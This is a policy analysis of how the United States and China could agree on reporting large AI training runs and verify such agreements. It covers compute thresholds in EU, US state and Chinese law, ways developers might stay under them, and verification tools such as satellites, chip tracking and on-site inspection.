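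Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI and industry would run a consortium to develop verification technology, including a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Washington would use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to work out ways of checking compliance. IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead. From Washington's point of view, these controls are compatible with the dialogue, but Chinese negotiators would probably see them as evidence that the American offer to cooperate is insincere.

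### Why this is harder than reporting or testing

A reporting rule lets a developer finish its training run, and a country benefits from testing its own models whatever its rival does. A slowdown has neither advantage, and its C in the fourth test is negative, possibly by a large amount.

Verification must therefore be fast. If one party secretly returns to full speed while the other remains paused, it gains a month for every month that passes before anyone notices. With leads of about six months, the lead would already have changed hands if inspectors took half a year to discover a hidden project. Past arms control offers little reassurance. Anthropic observes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the verification regimes for earlier weapons took decades to build.

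A government that wanted to cheat might not need to hide it. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets existing chips stay in use under monitoring, partly because people want to keep using current models. A government could therefore expel the inspectors and resume training with the hardware already in place. Dismantling the chips and the factories might give the other side a decade or more of warning, but it would also deprive both countries of AI services they already use.

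A common ceiling would also upset the balance between the two countries, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American technological lead. Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States is easier for Washington to accept, but Beijing sees it as a promise of permanent inferiority. An agreement might have to let each side keep something the other dislikes, such as an American advantage in existing chips and a Chinese right to keep making its own.

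Neither country has much domestic practice to build on. The United States has no cap on training, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing even for the release of a new model. Bessent and He Lifeng also lack the power to close data centres or forbid research. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and describe a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency. IFP has much more modest aims but would start the dialogue in nearly the same place. Both proposals depend on each government knowing which large training runs are under way in its own country, since a government can't agree to limit runs it doesn't know about.

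## Reporting large training runs

Requiring developers to report large training runs is the most direct way for a government to learn which ones are under way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include reports on how compute is used. The United States briefly collected information of this kind in 2024, and the European Union (EU) now requires some of it.

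### From an estimate to a report

The developer estimates how much compute a training run will take and files a report if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Under the 2023 US executive order, the report covered the run, the results of safety tests and the measures protecting the model from theft.

For most language models, the estimate needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose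 AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those N should be the number of active parameters.

Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just under a threshold of 10^26, so the developer would not have to report the run. But developers now follow the initial training with reinforcement learning and other refinements. If these add 10 per cent, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Even 5 per cent would be enough. Whether the rule applies to this model therefore depends on which stages of training it counts.

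A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Twenty thousand H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed would need about 139 days for the initial training in the example. The owner of a data centre can make this calculation without knowing anything about the model, which is useful when the developer is a tenant.

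Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. If the developer in the example reports 9.6 × 10^25, the true figure could be from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. Two honest developers could therefore put identical runs on opposite sides of the threshold. A domestic regulator can settle such a case by asking to see the calculations, but two rival governments might argue about it for months.

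The US and China would also have to agree on which compute to count. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety evaluations doesn't count, and neither does compute for failed experiments that contributed nothing to the model itself, even if the researchers learned from them.

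### The thresholds in law

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered the owners of very large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, according to the computer scientist Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The government began collecting information in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalised it, IFP notes. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

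The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Since companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main run starts. The developer in the example would have to give notice at that stage, although the run would not pass 10^25 FLOP until about two weeks after it began.

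The notification only has to contain the compute figure, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer reached it. The developer then has separate duties to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules cover any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a Chinese developer that sells a large model in Europe must report its compute to the Commission just as an American one must. If companies comply, the Commission could learn more about large runs in the two countries than either national government learns from its own developers.

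California and New York use compute differently. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses it only to decide which developers the law covers. The threshold is training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the extra 10 per cent in the example would bring its developer under the law. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They don't have to disclose how much compute they used or announce a run.

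The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute definition and revenue test. It also requires a disclosure statement listing the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but again no compute figure. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

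| Rule | Trigger | Does the developer report the run's compute? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | Yes, as part of a wider report | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, usually before training | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No | From 1 January 2027 |
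| China's generative AI measures | A service offered to the public | No | In force |

No federal rule has replaced the 2023 order. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would require independent audits, would also have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Washington would then receive regular reports on risks, but not on the size of training runs.

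### What China requires at home

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very large model for months before it has to file anything.

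None of these duties depends on training compute, and no Chinese rule in force appears to use a training-compute threshold. In 2024 a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would have put special duties on foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use. They did not specify the level, and the government has not adopted the draft.

China's Cyberspace Administration already receives documents from every major Chinese developer and can require a provider to explain the source, type and scale of its training data. If it also asked for the number of active parameters, it could combine that with the scale of the data (D in the formula) to estimate the compute itself. It would also need to ask before training rather than before release, which would be a harder change.

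### What the two governments could exchange

At a minimum, American and Chinese officials could agree on a method for counting compute, including how to treat reinforcement learning, discarded samples and borrowed weights. They could do this without revealing anything about a particular model. It would fit the Chinese wish, expressed before the November session, to begin with common categories.

With a common method, the two governments could exchange counts of large training runs. Every six months, for example, each might tell the other that its companies had completed four runs between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and two larger ones. Bands this wide would make the 30 per cent error much less important, though a run near a boundary could still end up in the wrong band. The counts would show whether the number of very large runs was rising, which each government now has to infer from product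 releases, chip sales and intelligence. Neither government would learn from them who the developers were or what the models can do.

A notice for each completed run would provide more information. It could include the developer's name, the run's size band, the month training ended, and whether the developer had tested the model for specified dangers. Most of this becomes public anyway when a company releases a model, so the notice would be most useful for models a company keeps for its own use.

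Notice before each run would be the most valuable kind of reporting and the hardest to obtain. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other at least a day before launching a strategic ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Notice of a training run would instead give governments time to ask questions about an unusually large one. But it would also reveal more than a launch notice does, because competitors would learn when to expect the next model and roughly how big it will be. Companies would object, and both governments would probably take their side.

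The US government could not currently give even a simple count of large training runs from official reports, because no American law requires companies to report the figures. It could ask the handful of companies that train at this scale to supply them voluntarily, or use the Defense Production Act again.

### A Chinese run in a rented data centre

Chinese companies also train models on chips outside China. The White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP describes as the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips rented through cloud services in Thailand. If the claim is true, a rule that required each government to report only the runs on its own territory would not cover that run, because China would have no duty to report it and Thailand would not be a party to the agreement.

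The simplest solution is to assign each run to the country whose company controls the model. China would report Moonshot's run wherever the chips were, and the United States would report an American company's run in the Gulf. The rule would need a test of control so that a company could not avoid reporting by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. The test could use the California law's definition of an affiliate, which covers any company that controls another, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it.

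The owner of the data centre could supply a second report. Cloud companies know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for them. The 2023 order also called on American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. A cloud company could multiply chip-hours by chip speed, as in the example, and tell its government when a customer passed a threshold. The two governments could then compare the developer's report with the data centre owner's, as long as each report identified the run clearly enough that it wasn't counted twice.

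Beijing has a strong reason to leave out training runs that Chinese companies conduct overseas. A report that a leading Chinese model depended on rented American chips would help people in Washington who want to restrict such rentals. China might ask for a promise that American officials would not use the reports to enforce export controls. Any administration would be very unlikely to make that promise, and Congress would be even less likely to accept it. An agreement that left out overseas runs would be easier to sign, but its counts would understate what Chinese companies had trained.

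### Does compute track danger?

A reporting threshold makes sense only if large runs are more likely than small ones to produce dangerous models. There is a reasonable case that they are. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and more of both has usually produced a more capable and more general model. Compute is also one of the few relevant facts that a developer knows before training starts, when there is no model to test.

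But compute is only a proxy, and the European Commission calls it an "imperfect" one. The Commission gives examples of models, such as a chess program or a weather model, that cross its lower threshold for general-purpose models without being general. A small model trained on biological data could also be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations, which is presumably why the 2023 order gave such models a threshold a thousand times lower.

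EU law treats its compute threshold as a presumption that either side can challenge. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A US–China agreement could hardly copy this, because neither country would let the other designate its models. But it could use compute as a first filter and rely on tests to judge how dangerous a model is.

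The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time as training methods and data improve, though estimates of how fast differ widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. IFP suggests the factor may be at least ten, but its estimate also includes gains from refining models after initial training and giving them better tools. A year later, a developer could match the example's capabilities with about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at a factor of three, or 9.6 × 10^24 at a factor of ten, which is below even the EU threshold.

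Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled about every year, according to Samar Ansari. The table applies these rates to the example and assumes they will continue, which is uncertain.

| Years later | Compute to match the example, if efficiency improves 3x a year | The same, at 10x a year | A frontier run that starts at the example's size and grows 4x a year |
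|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 6.1 × 10^27 |

People who want to update a threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to identify the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as frontier runs grow. Samar Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26 for roughly this reason, with regular reviews afterwards. If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall. The two governments would have to agree on the aim before choosing a number. A rising threshold is more practical for a dialogue between two countries that both worry mainly about the frontier, but it would do little about the spread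 of dangerous capabilities to non-state actors.

### How a developer could stay below the threshold

A law can easily cover reinforcement learning, but the compute it uses is harder to measure. During this stage a model produces many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses the better ones to adjust it. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, or roughly 8N in total. In the example, 10 per cent of extra compute would be enough to generate and train on about three trillion tokens. If the developer discarded most attempts, it would use the same compute but train on far fewer tokens. A report that gave only the amount of text in the original training set would leave out all of this compute.

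The California and New York laws count the compute used to train and modify a model, and the EU counts the compute used to improve it before deployment, but none of them counts the compute used to run it after release. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. A developer could therefore stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and get better results by running the model for longer. Reports from the owners of large clusters, like those under the 2023 order, would partly fill this gap because they cover the capacity to run models as well as to train them.

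Distillation is a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^10 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens, of which 10^12 are outputs of the example model. The training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the outputs takes another 8 × 10^23. The total of 6.8 × 10^24 is below every threshold in the table of laws except the 2023 order's figure for biological data, which did not apply to general models. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the example model. A company that buys the outputs from a foreign competitor cannot reliably work out the compute used to generate them, because it doesn't know how many parameters the competitor's model has.

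New York's original bill treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, but the 2026 amendment dropped the clause. A similar clause in a US–China agreement would be awkward, because a Chinese company that reported such a model would be admitting to something American agencies have called malicious. Distillation is somewhat less worrying because, as IFP observes, a small model benefits less from copying a large one, so a company that wants to come close to the best models this way still needs a lot of compute.

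A developer might also spread one run over several cloud companies, so that none of them sees enough chips to report it. The developer would still have to lie to avoid reporting the run itself, because its own duty covers the whole model. Dividing the training between separate developers would be a more effective way to avoid reporting. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind any existing weights that a developer merges or builds into a new model. However, a company that modifies someone else's model is generally presumed to have made a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. For the example model, that is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could download its weights and add 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for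 a new model, without triggering the presumption.

No wording of an agreement can ensure that military training runs are reported. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence, and the California and New York laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. China's measures cover services for the public. If a bilateral agreement also excluded military projects, either government could move a sensitive run into a military programme and stop reporting it. The agreement could instead require each government to report a total that included military runs without identifying them, but neither side could easily check the other's total. For now the exclusion matters less than it seems to, because companies carry out the largest known runs and both armed forces use commercial models. It would matter much more if either government built its own frontier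 laboratory.

### Moving thresholds and company spending

Governments could respond to falling compute requirements by lowering the threshold on a schedule. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering the same capability. Each reduction would bring in more companies, including many far from the frontier, and smaller data centres that are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working because the amount of compute it must control has become too small the "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

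A fixed schedule could also prove wrong, given the gap between estimates of three and ten, so regular review is safer. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further and let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to the California State Assembly. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and that SB 53 followed as a milder version. For the US and China, an annual meeting of technical staff with power to propose a new threshold would be enough, and it would give their dialogue a specific task.

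Another option is to apply the threshold to a company's total spending on training compute instead of to each run. New York's original act applied to developers that had spent $100 million on training compute, and it covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A spending test handles efficiency gains well, because a company that can train the same model for a third of the price usually spends the savings on a better one. It also stops a company from avoiding the rule by training several models just under the limit.

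Training costs are hard to compare across countries. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, the initial run in the example would cost about $133 million. A Chinese company with subsidised electricity or its own chips might record a much lower cost for the same work, and a state laboratory might record none. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by valuing compute at its average market rental price. Two governments could do the same with an agreed price per chip-hour, but that would amount to measuring each company's total compute, so they might as well use that directly. A reporting duty on any company that uses more than a set amount of compute for AI development in a year seems the best basis for an exchange, although it would still leave out small developers that rely on distillation.

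### How reporting does on the five tests

Reporting has more domestic precedent than a slowdown, but the precedent is limited. American companies have given their government this kind of information once, and two US states have written compute thresholds into law. China has a regulator with experience handling filings and the legal power to ask about training data. But neither national government now requires developers to report how much compute a training run uses, so an agreement would have to create that requirement in both countries.

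Exchanging only counts would have little effect on the balance between the two countries. American companies have much more compute, ten times as much by IFP's estimate, so a threshold of 10^26 would probably make Washington disclose more runs than Beijing. A lower threshold would even out the counts. China might object because a very low count would draw attention to its shortage of chips. Still, IFP argues that the leading companies in both countries already understand most industry-wide technical measures, and a half-yearly count is less sensitive than many of those.

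Cheating would also do limited damage. A government that collected honest reports would know more about its own companies even if its rival sent false ones, and it would have revealed only a few numbers. Suppose, using invented values, that K (the payoff if both sides comply) is 2 and C (the payoff if only the rival cheats) is −0.1. The exchange is then worth having if the rival is more than about 5 per cent likely to comply. Advance notice of each run is riskier, because a cheating rival learns the other side's plans and reveals none of its own. If K is 3 and C is −2, again invented values, the rival must be more than 40 per cent likely to comply.

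Bessent and He Lifeng could agree on a common method of counting at one of their sessions, and probably on a trial exchange of totals. Neither runs the agencies that would collect the figures, but the White House can direct the Commerce Department, and the State Council can direct the Cyberspace Administration. The US government could ask a few companies to report voluntarily without a vote in Congress, but a permanent duty to report would probably require one unless Trump returned to the method Biden used.

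Verification is the weakest point. EU regulators rely on figures that developers calculate themselves, as American officials did under the 2023 order. Samar Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all have no independent technical way to confirm such figures or detect undeclared runs. If Beijing reported no runs above 10^26 FLOP for half a year, Washington could not tell from the report whether Chinese companies had lacked the chips, trained abroad or concealed the work.

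## Checking that reports and limits are true

To check a Chinese report that no large training runs had taken place, Washington would need to know where China's AI chips had been and what they had been computing. It would also need a plan for responding if the evidence contradicted the report.

A cheating government needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the easiest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a system of checks as roughly as strong as its weakest part. Close monitoring of every declared data centre would not detect a rival training its models in an undeclared one.

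Checks also differ in how much cooperation they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts them into three groups: methods that need little or no access to the other country, inspections that need its permission, and methods that need common rules about hardware. The US and China have not agreed to inspections or hardware rules, so for now each must rely on its own satellites and spies and on public records.

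### Finding large data centres

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts (MW) of power and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Operators usually cool such a site with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones, so this equipment looks unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of air-cooled equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container.

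Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single program, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres from above. It found every data centre over 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit of detection could be lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

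But the figure could be too optimistic, because it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put its chips underground, or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The program's success rate at finding data centres also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings it would flag by mistake. In a country the size of China, even a low rate of false alarms could leave analysts with thousands of buildings to check.

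Electricity records could narrow the search for data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. The suspected country's government would also have to hand over the records, which belong to utilities there.

### What a hidden site could train

The importance of a hidden site depends on how long it would need for a prohibited run. At 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed of 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips would manage:

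10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The table repeats the calculation for other sites and other sizes of run.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
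| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP fairly well, if they work as well as claimed. Any site small enough to escape them would need more than nine months to reach that limit, and in that time an employee might talk or an intelligence agency might notice the purchases. Satellites are poorly suited to enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, because 1,000 hidden chips could reach it in a month.

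The 290 days will also shrink. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a year from now the site could produce an equally capable model in 96 days. Better chips would also shorten the time. Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the limit is on power (10 MW), and chips that do twice as much work for the same power would halve the time. A government could also link several small sites. According to Samar Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this can work for frontier models.

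The danger from a hidden 290-day training run depends on how fast declared runs are growing. Under a reporting agreement with no ceiling, frontier runs would keep growing about fourfold a year. The largest declared runs would be three times the size of the hidden one by the time it finished, so the cheat would have gained little. Under a joint slowdown, the same run could put the cheat in the lead. A government that only wanted to run extra copies of an existing model in secret could start on the first day, so none of these training times would protect its rival.

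### Counting and locating chips

Governments could also trace the chips rather than search for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. If each is about as powerful as an H100, a million chips could fill a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

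New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible today. But most of the supply chain lies in the United States or in places friendly to it, so Washington could learn a lot about foreign chips reaching China without Beijing's help. It would learn much less about chips that China makes for itself.

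A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that engineers have built a rough version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. It estimates that the method could be in use within about a year and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial compared with the price of the chips. But an owner can delay replies to make a chip's position uncertain, and chips in a crate or a warehouse can't reply at all.

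Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to an embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has secretly moved a fraction f of its chips, the chance that n random requests include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With a tenth of the chips missing, 22 requests give a 90 per cent chance of catching the owner. Avellar and Grunewald designed this scheme for American export controls. A reciprocal version would require American companies to deliver chips to Chinese diplomats, which is hard to imagine at present.

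### Inspecting a declared site

Physical inspection is the most established method. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the racks, compare a sample of serial numbers with the declaration, and check that the machines work. Samar Ansari rates this as usable now, as do Avellar and Grunewald, though it requires many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

A 2026 criminal case shows why inspectors should do more than read labels. American prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers, so they filled a facility with dummies bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A government could stage a much more convincing deception. Inspectors could detect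 a dummy by having each chip sign a message while powered on, provided that nobody had copied the real chip's key.

Even an honest inspection confirms only that the chips are present, not how they are used. The same chips can run models for customers and train a prohibited model on the same day.

### Establishing what the chips are running

Power meters show roughly how heavily a site is being used. Software can reveal more by also analysing network traffic and the activity of individual chips. Samar Ansari reports that such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody was trying to fool it. No published study measures how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

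AI chips could themselves record what they run. Many modern chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could issue a signed certificate stating which program ran on which data, and an inspector could check the certificate without seeing the data. In principle this gives a more complete picture than any other method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip, and manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in hardware they have already sold. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a US–China agreement, each side would also have to trust certificates from chips that its rival may have designed or made.

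Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can build them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors check whether it matches the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, still only a schematic design, with one gateway device on the line that connects a whole cluster to the outside world. Inspectors could later compare the traffic it captured with the developer's declarations.

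Inspectors could also re-run samples of the training. The developer would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it trained on next. An inspector would choose random segments between saves, repeat the training from the saved weights on a trusted computer, and check that the result is close to the next saved version. Inspectors couldn't require an exact match, because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

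Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP consists of 100,000 equal segments, of which the developer has faked 1 per cent. By the formula for missing chips, re-running 230 random segments gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a fake. That takes 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a manageable amount of computing that would occupy 1,000 H100s for about a week at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Re-running segments may not be enough to catch cheating, though, because researchers have found ways to produce plausible records of training that never took place. Inspectors need further tests to detect those records.

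Re-running also can't reveal a second, undeclared job on the same chips. To find one, inspectors need to compare the declared work with the site's capacity. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the developer declares a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, capacity for another 1.1 × 10^25 is unaccounted for. The chips either stood idle for about a third of the time, which a power meter would show, or did other work.

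Such accounts are only as accurate as the measurements. A 10 per cent error at this site amounts to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. At a site ten times larger, the same percentage error would hide a training run three times the EU's reporting threshold.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to check limits on research and concludes that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be best at exposing secret projects. Both are available now. Scher suggests modelling a whistleblower programme on the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. But an engineer who exposed a secret Chinese project would risk far more than a job. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which Beijing would regard as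 recruiting spies.

### How to check without learning secrets

An inspector who can examine a model's weights can also steal them. A full list of data centres reveals how many chips a country has, and in China's case perhaps how many it obtained despite American export controls. Military work is harder still to verify. Exempting military data centres would leave a loophole, but if an agreement covers them, foreign inspectors will want to enter buildings that most of the country's own officials aren't allowed to enter.

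Most proposed solutions keep the sensitive data in a place that both sides control. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues, combines simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres with one shared data centre for the private calculations. Baker and colleagues explain how such a centre could work. The inspecting country supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected country controls the building, searches people as they leave, and allows only a short answer such as "passed" to go out, not the model weights being checked.

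The limit on outgoing information protects a model's weights very well. A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, so copying it out of the centre at a limit of one kilobyte a day would take about two million years. The limit protects ideas much less well, because a kilobyte can hold a short paragraph and, as Scher notes, valuable methods are often small pieces of knowledge. The inspected country would therefore need to read every outgoing message as well as measure its length.

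The monitoring devices are a risk too, since a network tap could contain a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. Lists of chips may be easier to accept. Baker and colleagues describe a data centre's location as less sensitive than its contents, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

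### Why experts disagree about readiness

Samar Ansari, one of the more cautious authors, finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as chips that count their own operations and reliable proof of training, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that the on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. He based his ratings on his own judgement of published research and did not formally survey engineers.

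*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after large investments in new equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten go further and treat monitoring known data centres as a solved technical problem.

These positions are closer than they look. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence depends on being able to have a site switched off, as a last resort, if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. Confirming that chips are off is easy. But most governments would want permitted uses to continue, and inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted from prohibited work, which still needs research. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. For an agreement between these two countries, the cautious view is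 more convincing.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites with unusual cooling | In use, but unreliable for small or disguised sites |
| Chip sales and production records | Who owns most chips | In use, with perhaps a million chips unaccounted for |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a working chip is | Prototype; about a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
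| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a declared site | Ready, if the other country consents |
| Power meters | How hard a site is working | Ready for rough totals only |
| On-chip certificates | Which program ran on which data | Years of research, then years to spread |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Early pilots |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared training took place | Early pilots; security unproven |

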